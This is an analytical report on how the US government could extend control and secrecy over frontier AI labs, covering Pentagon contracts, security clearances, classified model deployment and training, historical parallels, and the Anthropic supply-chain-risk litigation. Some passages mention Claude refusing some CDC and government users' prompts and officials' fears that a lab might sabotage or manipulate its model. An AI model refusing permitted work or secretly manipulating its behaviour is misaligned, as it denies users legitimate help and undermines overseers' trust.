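OpenAI has very little financial need of the Pentagon. Its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract is about 1 per cent of $20 billion. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that annualized revenue had reached nearly $70 billion, which would reduce the contract's share to about 0.3 per cent. Even these percentages probably overstate what the contract brings in, because the ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend over the contract's whole life, and it could spend less and spread the payments over several years. But they leave out OpenAI's other sales to government.

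The sums are also small for the Pentagon. The four ceilings total $800 million, less than 0.1 per cent of a budget that Biddle puts at nearly $1 trillion.

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it disclosed that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. On its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, that would be under $46 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a handful of businesses brought in far more revenue than the whole US government. Anthropic's revenue grew after its break with the Pentagon, from $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according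 to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

Revenue understates how much government business is worth to AI labs, partly because the labs have offered agencies their products for almost nothing. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and OpenAI and Google made similar offers, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*. The companies presumably expect to gain something else, such as later sales or goodwill in Washington.

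The government can also hurt a lab in ways unrelated to its own purchases. Anthropic warned investors that official hostility could spread to its commercial customers and partners, citing the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hegseth had already told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic could easily survive without the Pentagon's money, but it might lose a large part of its market under a lasting order like Hegseth's. SpaceX also has more to lose as a government supplier. In its filing, it called strong relationships with US government agencies critical to its business.

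### Which side gains power

One view is that a state will demand control of a supplier it cannot replace. A general cannot let a private company switch off or restrict something that troops need in battle, and if no competitor can step in, the state's only remaining option is to take away the company's freedom to refuse. The Pentagon used this reasoning against Anthropic when it declared that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability.

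Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue the opposite, that dependence gives companies power over the state. They trace the problem to a long decline in public control. During the Second World War, US planners dictated terms to industry, allocated scarce materials and set prices. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left technology development to private companies and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. The military now rents most of its AI, which limits its ability to examine or change the models that inform its decisions. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System even though public money paid for its development.

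The dispute with Anthropic supports the first reading up to a point. The Pentagon pressed hardest in February, when it had no other model on its classified systems, and Hegseth threatened to compel the company to cooperate under a wartime production law. He then dropped the threat. OpenAI was ready to sign, so the Pentagon could replace Anthropic and had less reason to control it. Even in February, the Pentagon's demands concerned the use of Claude, not Anthropic's research.

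Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms but could not get its own accepted, so it kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Toh and Mullins's argument about corporate power concerns the industry as a whole, so one company's loss does not refute it. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven leaves Palantir in charge of the platform and the armed forces still renting their models from a few companies.

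They propose that the government rebuild its own expertise and its control over key parts of the AI infrastructure, particularly data, while still buying commercial technology where that makes sense. A Pentagon with those abilities would have less need to control a lab, but it would also be better equipped to run an AGI project if it decided to.

### Several suppliers as a way out

Michael wants to solve both problems by buying from several labs. This protects the Pentagon if one supplier refuses a job, raises its price or falls behind, and Michael has said that different models suit different missions. It also weakens the case for taking control of a lab, since an official who can switch to Gemini has little reason to fight OpenAI in court.

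The protection only works if the spare model is ready. Someone has to install it on each classified network, test it on military tasks and maintain its connections to other software while most people are using another model. This takes money and computing capacity, and Stanley says computing capacity is already short. A budget official looking for savings might well ask why the Pentagon is paying for three models when one is enough for the work.

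On balance, buying from several labs is a good defence against a quarrel with one company, and it probably makes a takeover of any single lab less likely. But it offers little protection against a shortage or refusal that affects the whole industry. If the leading labs agreed to slow down, for example, a force that wanted the next generation of models could not get them by switching suppliers. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has already objected to calls for a slowdown, describing one as "unilateral disarmament". In most cases, switching models also leaves a force dependent on the same platform and cloud service.

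### The case of integrated circuits

The US government had far more buying power over the early makers of integrated circuits, or microchips, than it has over AI labs. Some of the first large orders were for the Minuteman II nuclear missile and the guidance computer for the Apollo moon programme. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives the yearly figures. The last column below is the book's figure for total output multiplied by the government's share.

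| Year | US output ($ million) | Average price per chip | Government share | Government purchases ($ million, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 57 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 78 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 115 |

The government's purchases rose every year, but its share fell because the commercial market grew faster. Manufacturers had learned to make chips in quantity by filling military and space orders, and lower prices then brought in computer makers and other private buyers.

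If the first reading were right, the US government should have moved towards state control in the early 1960s, when its nuclear missiles needed chips from a handful of companies. It did not take over Texas Instruments or Fairchild. It set strict specifications, and military buyers commonly insisted on a second source (another manufacturer able to make the same part). This counts against the idea that dependence by itself leads to control. But a chipmaker with only one customer could hardly defy that customer, so the government already had most of the influence it wanted.

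The Pentagon's influence over chip design declined along with its share of the market. By 1980 it was paying for a programme to develop fast military chips, partly because commercial manufacturers had little reason to design for such a small customer. This fits what Toh and Mullins say about the loss of public control over technology. But chipmakers did not gain power over military operations, because a chip inside a missile works whether or not its maker approves of the target. An AI lab, by contrast, can train a model to refuse some requests, write limits into the contract and hold back the next version.

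A second source is also harder to arrange for AI models than for chips, which two factories can make to the same design. Models from different labs behave differently, so a military command that switches has to test its tools again. To get a true second source for Claude, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to give the model's weights to another company.

The chip industry relied mainly on government purchases for years, whereas the leading AI labs were selling mainly to businesses and the public before the Pentagon became a serious buyer. The Pentagon therefore has little chance of directing their research by threatening to spend its money elsewhere. In the late 1980s, more than twenty years after the government had stopped buying most of the country's chips, Washington used political pressure and then law to intervene in the ownership of chipmakers. Officials opposed the Japanese company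 Fujitsu's bid for the chipmaker Fairchild in 1987, and Fujitsu withdrew it. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

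## How secrecy could spread from using models to building them

The Pentagon spends too little on AI to steer the labs' research, but it can attach conditions to secret work. These conditions apply to a company's owners, managers and staff as well as its product, and most of them don't restrict research. For the argument to hold, secrecy has to extend to the people who design and train the next model.

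### Clearing a company and its owners

A company needs a facility clearance, an official judgement that the whole organisation can keep secrets, to handle classified material. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that a contract requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets contractors for the Pentagon, then examines the company's ownership and management, and the company signs an agreement to follow federal security rules. Its most senior manager, the chair of its board and its main security officers need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors do not need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified matters.

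DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The immediate result for a lab is a security office, a few cleared executives and a programme to detect insiders who might leak. A researcher without a clearance would hardly notice. The clearance affects the chief executive more, because a chief executive who learns secrets about a foreign AI programme may change the lab's priorities without being able to tell the researchers why.

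DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company must make several disclosures, including any foreign holder of 5 per cent or more of a class of its shares, any foreign directors, and whether foreign customers together supply 30 per cent or more of its revenue. None of these automatically rules out a clearance. If a foreign investor is small and has no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. If a foreign owner has real power over the company, DCSA can insist on outside directors who are cleared US citizens, or make the owner hand its voting rights to such people.

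These rules mainly affect how a lab raises money. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, and labs that need tens of billions of dollars for data centres will want more investors like it. A lab with a clearance has to keep such stakes small or passive, or accept DCSA's conditions. This gives officials some influence over the lab's ownership, but not over what it trains.

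### Clearing the staff

Each employee who will handle secrets needs a security clearance, which the employer must sponsor. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. The investigation covers finances, criminal records, drug use and ties abroad, and can take many months. People with clearances must report foreign travel and contacts, and they sign a lifelong promise not to disclose secrets. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit their writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it.

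That last rule seriously restricts scientists. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", as well as engineers. It expects these researchers to help improve the military systems over time. Alignment researchers' findings also affect how a lab trains its next model. Some researchers therefore already have clearances, although having a few cleared specialists is very different from requiring clearances across a research department.

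### Installing a model on a secret network

The lab, or a cloud company acting for it, copies the weights to a data centre that the government has accredited for classified work. Officials test the system, and one of them formally accepts the remaining risk and authorises its use. The network has no connection to the public internet, so prompts, answers and error logs stay inside it. Each new version requires another transfer and a repeat of at least some of the tests.

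Most AI labs don't own suitable facilities, so they rely on other companies. Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the software platform and the cloud for Claude under a 2024 deal (German 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to add capacity by running CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for highly sensitive intelligence (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

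Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Once Claude Gov runs on the government's systems, Anthropic has no access to it. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its limits on military use and had to rely on the contract. It also does not see the complaints and failures that help a lab improve a commercial product. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary version of Claude refused some of its prompts, Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. On a classified network, someone with a security clearance would have to explain such a fault without revealing what the user was doing.

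OpenAI negotiated closer contact with the military. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and updates, so it can check for itself whether the military respects the agreed limits. This requires more of its staff to hold clearances. A lab needs cleared staff to supervise secret uses of its model, and the most useful are those who understand how the lab trains its models. A lab's own safety commitments can therefore spread secrecy to the people who build its models.

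A military customer that locks a lab out of the finished copy of its model can still worry about how the lab designed it. The Pentagon at first justified its measures against Anthropic by claiming that the company could access Claude after installation. It later backed away from that claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no good reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. In a parallel case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A customer with that fear would want to inspect the training, which would bring officials, and probably clearance rules, into the lab's main work.

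### Training on classified data

Military users can give a model secret documents without changing its weights, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a secure library containing only documents the analyst may read, and gives the relevant passages to the model for that one answer. Many systems delete the exchange when the session ends.

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a much bigger step, which was to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the plan, drawing on an MIT Technology Review interview with a defence official. The training would use a copy of the model inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only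 in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

The plan settles who owns the data but not whether the resulting weights would be secret. Existing rules suggest that they would be. Under the executive order that governs classification, a new document that restates classified information takes on the same classification. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, so security officials would almost certainly treat weights trained on secret reports as secret too. The lab would then have helped make a model that most of its own staff could not access, and it could not merge those weights back into its public model, so the two versions would diverge further.

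The intelligence agencies' own rules also give them a reason to limit how much secret data they put in one model. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. An analyst who covers Iraq should not be able to ask for the names of sources in China. An agency could train a separate model for each group of readers, which would be expensive, or keep its best-guarded secrets in the libraries.

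People can still carry knowledge from secret work back into commercial development. An engineer who finds that a training method helps a military model interpret radar images can use the same method on a commercial model without disclosing any secrets. The Pentagon wanted some exchange of this kind. According to the 2025 contracts that Biddle obtained, the military's briefings for the labs serve "to inform development / release of technologies". The contracts also refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. These passages are the best documentary evidence of a link between secret work and development, but they don't show that any lab changed its training. A lab that chose training tasks based on a classified briefing would need security clearances for the staff who chose them.

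### Secret tests of public models

Government tests before release involve the lab's main model, so they could bring secrecy into development more directly than a military contract does. The June 2026 executive order created a voluntary channel that includes what The Cairo Review calls classified benchmarking, meaning tests whose contents are secret.

The procedure for these tests is also secret. Officials finished it by their August 1 deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. They then briefed a few companies and told them it would not be published. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The review reportedly covers only closed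 models, whose developers do not release the weights (The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*). Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, expects that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, as well as how people use it.

If a secret test showed that a new model was too good at hacking into power stations, the lab would have to retrain it or add safeguards. The engineers doing this would need to know what the model had done, but officials could tell them only if they had clearances. Otherwise, officials could report only that the model had failed, and the engineers would have to guess why. Either way, the secret test would affect the design of a product for the public, even if the lab had never sold anything to the armed forces.

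Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, partly defends the secrecy. It accepts that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. Some of these concern offensive cyber operations, which any government would keep private. Officials also have good reason to hide the test questions, since a lab could otherwise train its model to pass. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules of the procedure. Outside scrutiny may also be getting harder. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally.

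### Pressures on research teams

The threat of foreign spying is a government's best reason to extend security into a lab's research. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, define five levels of security. Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and level 2 can stop skilled hackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 4 should stop routine operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and Nevo and colleagues think labs would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Those agencies share what they know about foreign spies only with people who have security clearances, so a lab's security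 engineers would need clearances first, and perhaps later every researcher with access to the weights would too.

A lab could keep a separate, heavily guarded copy of its model for the military without tightening security elsewhere. This would protect military data but do little to protect the technology, because a spy who stole the public model would get most of what the military version can do. A stronger argument against secrecy spreading is that strong security does not require secret research. A lab could protect its weights while still publishing its papers and hiring foreigners for work that does not involve direct access to the weights. Selling the model also limits how far a lab can isolate it, since serving millions of customers requires many connected machines. The pressure for secrecy is therefore likely to be greatest for models that a lab has trained but not released.

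Staff who move between secret and open teams create a different problem, because they cannot forget what they have learned. A lab can keep the teams apart, but then it needs two sets of experts in a field where the best are scarce. If it instead requires everyone to have a clearance, it will lose many of its foreign researchers. The second edition of the *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers at US institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those from China would not be US citizens, and some of those with citizenship would have close relatives in China, which can make a clearance harder to get. A government could make exceptions, as the US Army did when it let recent refugees work on the atomic bomb. Without them, a lab that required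 clearances for everyone would lose some of its best people to competitors, and this is probably the strongest check on the spread of secrecy.

Some research results are sensitive even if nobody used secret data to obtain them. For example, a way to train models at a tenth of the cost would help Chinese labs as much as American ones. Once officials have a say over such results, they will probably restrict too many, because they risk punishment for releasing a secret by mistake but rarely for withholding harmless information. In October 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, blamed outdated procedures for wrong classifications that trap vital data. The Air Force also mentioned frequent overclassification in an August notice, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

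Secrecy conflicts with researchers' interest in publishing and companies' interest in selling. The commercial interest is now the stronger one, because labs already keep many of their best methods from competitors. A company can share trade secrets with any employee or partner it trusts, including those in its London office, but it cannot share classified information so freely. A lab that accepted classification of its methods would therefore have to reorganise its work, even if it had never planned to publish them.

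Officials normally cannot classify research that a lab pays for itself, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Such research can still become secret if the lab agrees to secrecy in a contract or Congress passes a special law.

### Nuclear research

Congress passed such a law for nuclear research, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had no government contract and had never seen a classified document. It stayed secret unless the government released it.

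The rule affected private business. Around 1970 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, wanted to spend its own money on producing fusion energy with lasers. The Atomic Energy Commission held that the work overlapped with hydrogen bomb design and let the company continue only under a government contract, with the government controlling the secrets. The rule also had limits. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

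Frontier AI resembles nuclear research in that the same science has civilian and military uses, and only a few organisations can afford to work at the largest scale. Advanced chips are also scarce and traceable, somewhat like enriched uranium. But the US government built the nuclear industry in wartime secrecy, owned all the fissile material and had no commercial market to disrupt. AI researchers published the foundations of their field, and the labs already sell to a mass market. A born-secret law for AI would come too late to keep most existing knowledge secret. It could still cover future discoveries, such as a method for automating AI research, even if they were privately funded.

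### Academic cryptography

The NSA tried to restrain academic research on codes in the 1970s, after researchers at Stanford published a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In 1977 an NSA employee, who claimed to be writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that papers on encryption could break arms-export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford took legal advice and presented the research anyway. The following year the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one of them by a university professor, and lifted both within months after protests. The NSA then settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication.

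Export controls on encryption software lasted longer. In the 1990s software companies complained that foreign rivals were selling products they could not match, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments. Washington relaxed most of the rules in 2000. Secret research continued throughout. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered the central idea several years before the Stanford group found it independently, but GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997.

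Ideas about how to train AI models resemble cryptography in this respect. They can fit into a short paper, researchers in several countries work on the same problems, and businesses want the results. American restrictions would not stop Chinese labs from publishing their own research. A government is much more likely to succeed in controlling trained weights than the underlying ideas, because a frontier model requires an enormous data centre and the government could put pressure on a handful of companies. The NSA had to persuade a whole discipline, because a professor could invent a cipher with pencil and paper.

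### SpaceX

SpaceX has served both secret and public customers for years. Its Falcon 9 rocket launches commercial satellites, astronauts and American spy satellites. Its webcast of its first launch for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, in 2017 showed the returning booster but not the payload. It sells Starlink internet access to the public and a related satellite system, Starshield, to the government. Reuters reported in 2024 that the reconnaissance office had ordered hundreds of spy satellites from SpaceX under a $1.8 billion contract. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that even Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, lacked access to some of its classified programmes.

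The labs' current arrangements most resemble SpaceX's. A lab builds one base model, as SpaceX builds one rocket, and adapts a version for secret customers while public sales continue. SpaceX has also absorbed xAI, so its managers can apply their experience directly to a frontier lab. The comparison suggests that secret work can stay in one part of a company, at least while the government needs the public product to keep improving. It is weaker for models trained on classified data, because these models can retain secrets, unlike a rocket that has carried secret satellites.

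SpaceX also shows that national security rules can restrict who a company hires even for unclassified work. American arms-export law treats rocket designs as military technology, so engineers who work with them generally have to be US citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status, while other foreigners need special permission. SpaceX applies this rule to most of its technical jobs, including work on purely commercial launches. If Washington put the design of frontier models under the same law, a lab would have to keep many foreign researchers away from its most important work, even if it had never sold a model to the Pentagon.

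## What a government can compel an AI company to do

A lab accepts clearances and secret work because it wants the government as a customer. The US government also has legal powers over companies that refuse. The mildest is a contract term, which binds only a lab that signs it. Beyond that, officials can shut a lab out of government business, order it to put government work first or, at the extreme, take over its property. A state-run AGI project would require government power over the training of new models as well as the use of finished ones.

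### Contract terms

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A lab that agrees gives up the right to forbid military uses that the law allows, but it can still train its next model as it likes. If the lab breaks the contract, the government can normally end it and claim damages.

The phrase leaves the limits to existing law, which has few restrictions in some areas. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, for example. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive requiring appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the defence secretary can rewrite it.

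### The dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history of the dispute in its August 27, 2026 ruling, relying mostly on uncontested facts. Anthropic's policy for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei and Michael then exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

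Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the two threats rested on opposite claims about the company.

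Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

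In a memorandum dated March 2, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote that he thought they were "very close" to a deal, but the two sides never signed one.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safety measures as "safety theater". The eight companies that signed up for classified networks in May agreed to supply AI "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

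### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and a supplier has no standing to add rules of its own. Michael put it in terms of scale, in a remark that Toh and Mullins quote: a country cannot leave its military's rules and policies "in the hands of one private company". Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits in December 2025, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. His objection is that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful uses once the military relies on it. (The America First Policy Institute, where he published this,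 is a think tank close to the Trump administration.)

Anthropic said that it knew its models' weaknesses better than the customer did, and that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI surveillance can invade Americans' privacy in ways lawmakers never considered, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It saw its limits on Claude's use as part of why the company exists.

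Anthropic's argument is strongest on autonomous weapons, because the question there is whether the product works. Its argument on surveillance is more about what the law should be, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should decide that. The Pentagon's case justifies buying from another supplier, but it does not show why the government had to punish one that was already offering to leave.

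### Exclusion as a supply-chain risk

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Congress wrote both to keep dangerous equipment out of government computer systems, but defined the danger differently in each. Anthropic challenged them separately on March 9, in the district court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
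|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the danger | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, theft of data or other manipulation |
| Reach in this dispute | National security systems | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
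| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | The Pentagon won on September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on a contract term. She also found procedural failures. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, though the statute required him to. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its top intelligence official, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

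The D.C. Circuit took a different view. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need to secure AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on how the majority read the word "manipulate". The majority reasoned that a supplier manipulates how a product works when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, and that the supplier's motive does not matter under section 4713.

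The majority also drew on times when Claude had declined government users' requests. Judge Katsas wrote that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not mean to make a contractor choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking being labelled a national security threat.

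The California injunction therefore blocks one designation, while the other stays in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

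The two courts described Anthropic's power over Claude in different but compatible ways. Lin stressed that Anthropic has no control over a copy once it is delivered, while Katsas stressed that it can train a model to refuse requests before delivering it. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon can exclude a lab because of how it trained its model. A lab that wants defence contracts therefore has good reason to ask officials, before it starts training, which refusals they will tolerate.

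Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, also argues that Hegseth found reasons for his decision after he had made it.

### What expulsion does to state control

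Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a company whose model the Pentagon could not quickly replace. That he was considering compulsion supports the premise that control over AI development passes to the state.

The punishment he chose, expulsion, works against that premise, because a government that expels a lab gives up its contracts with the lab and most of its influence over how the lab works. Anthropic continued to choose its own research and sell to the public. Officials had no need to compel anyone because competitors were ready to take Anthropic's place. Officials might have acted differently if every leading lab had refused, or if Claude had been years ahead of its rivals.

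A government can still pressure a company by threatening to exclude it. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Most of that concern came from Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military contractors, which the government no longer defends. The surviving order covers work for the Pentagon, which matters far less to Anthropic than it would to a company built around defence sales.

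### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely gives its contracts this priority. A company that delays a private customer to comply has legal protection if the customer sues. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which for AI could include chips and space in data centres.

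Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress's 2018 extension ran until September 30, 2025, so Hegseth's threat in February 2026 depended on a later renewal, as would any order today.

The US government has already applied the Defense Production Act to AI in a mild form. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review recounts. The requirement, part of an executive order, gave officials information but no say over what a lab trained. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

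Whether the Act could force a lab to change a model is an open legal question. The government would have its best chance with an order for a model that already exists. Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov to the Pentagon, and the parties could have deleted the contract's restrictions without changing the model's weights. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

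Retraining is harder to demand. Anthropic cannot patch a trained Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and replace the old one, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case. The Commerce rules also let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, so Anthropic could argue that a Claude without its trained refusals is a different product from the one it supplies.

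The government could make a decent case that the Defense Production Act lets it order a lab to build a model the lab doesn't sell. Labs already make special versions for particular customers, such as Claude Gov, and the Act's definition of services includes work needed to develop a critical technology. In March 2020, Trump also invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which the company had never sold. But GM was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so no court had to rule on whether it could refuse.

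A case outside the Act dealt more directly with whether the government can compel a company to write software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help investigators break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was conscripting its engineers and forcing it to speak, since computer code can count as speech under the First Amendment. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the demand before a higher court could rule.

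The government could probably use a priority order to obtain an existing model, and might be able to obtain a modest adaptation of it. Such an order would be a weak basis for making a company build a new frontier model to the government's design, the power that matters most for a state-run AGI project. Engineers could also resign, since an order binds the company and not its staff. A general who suspected a supplier of sabotage would also have little reason to trust a model that the supplier had retrained under protest.

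Allocation could give officials more influence over research. A lab cannot train its next model without enough chips, and officials who decide where chips go can favour a military project over a commercial one. The Act sets a stricter test for controlling a civilian market this way. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market.

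### Seizure

The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. It makes seizure expensive but does not prohibit it, and owners often have to sue for the money afterwards. Model weights would probably qualify as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the clause can protect trade secrets. Compensation could exceed the value of the buildings and computers. After the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as rent.

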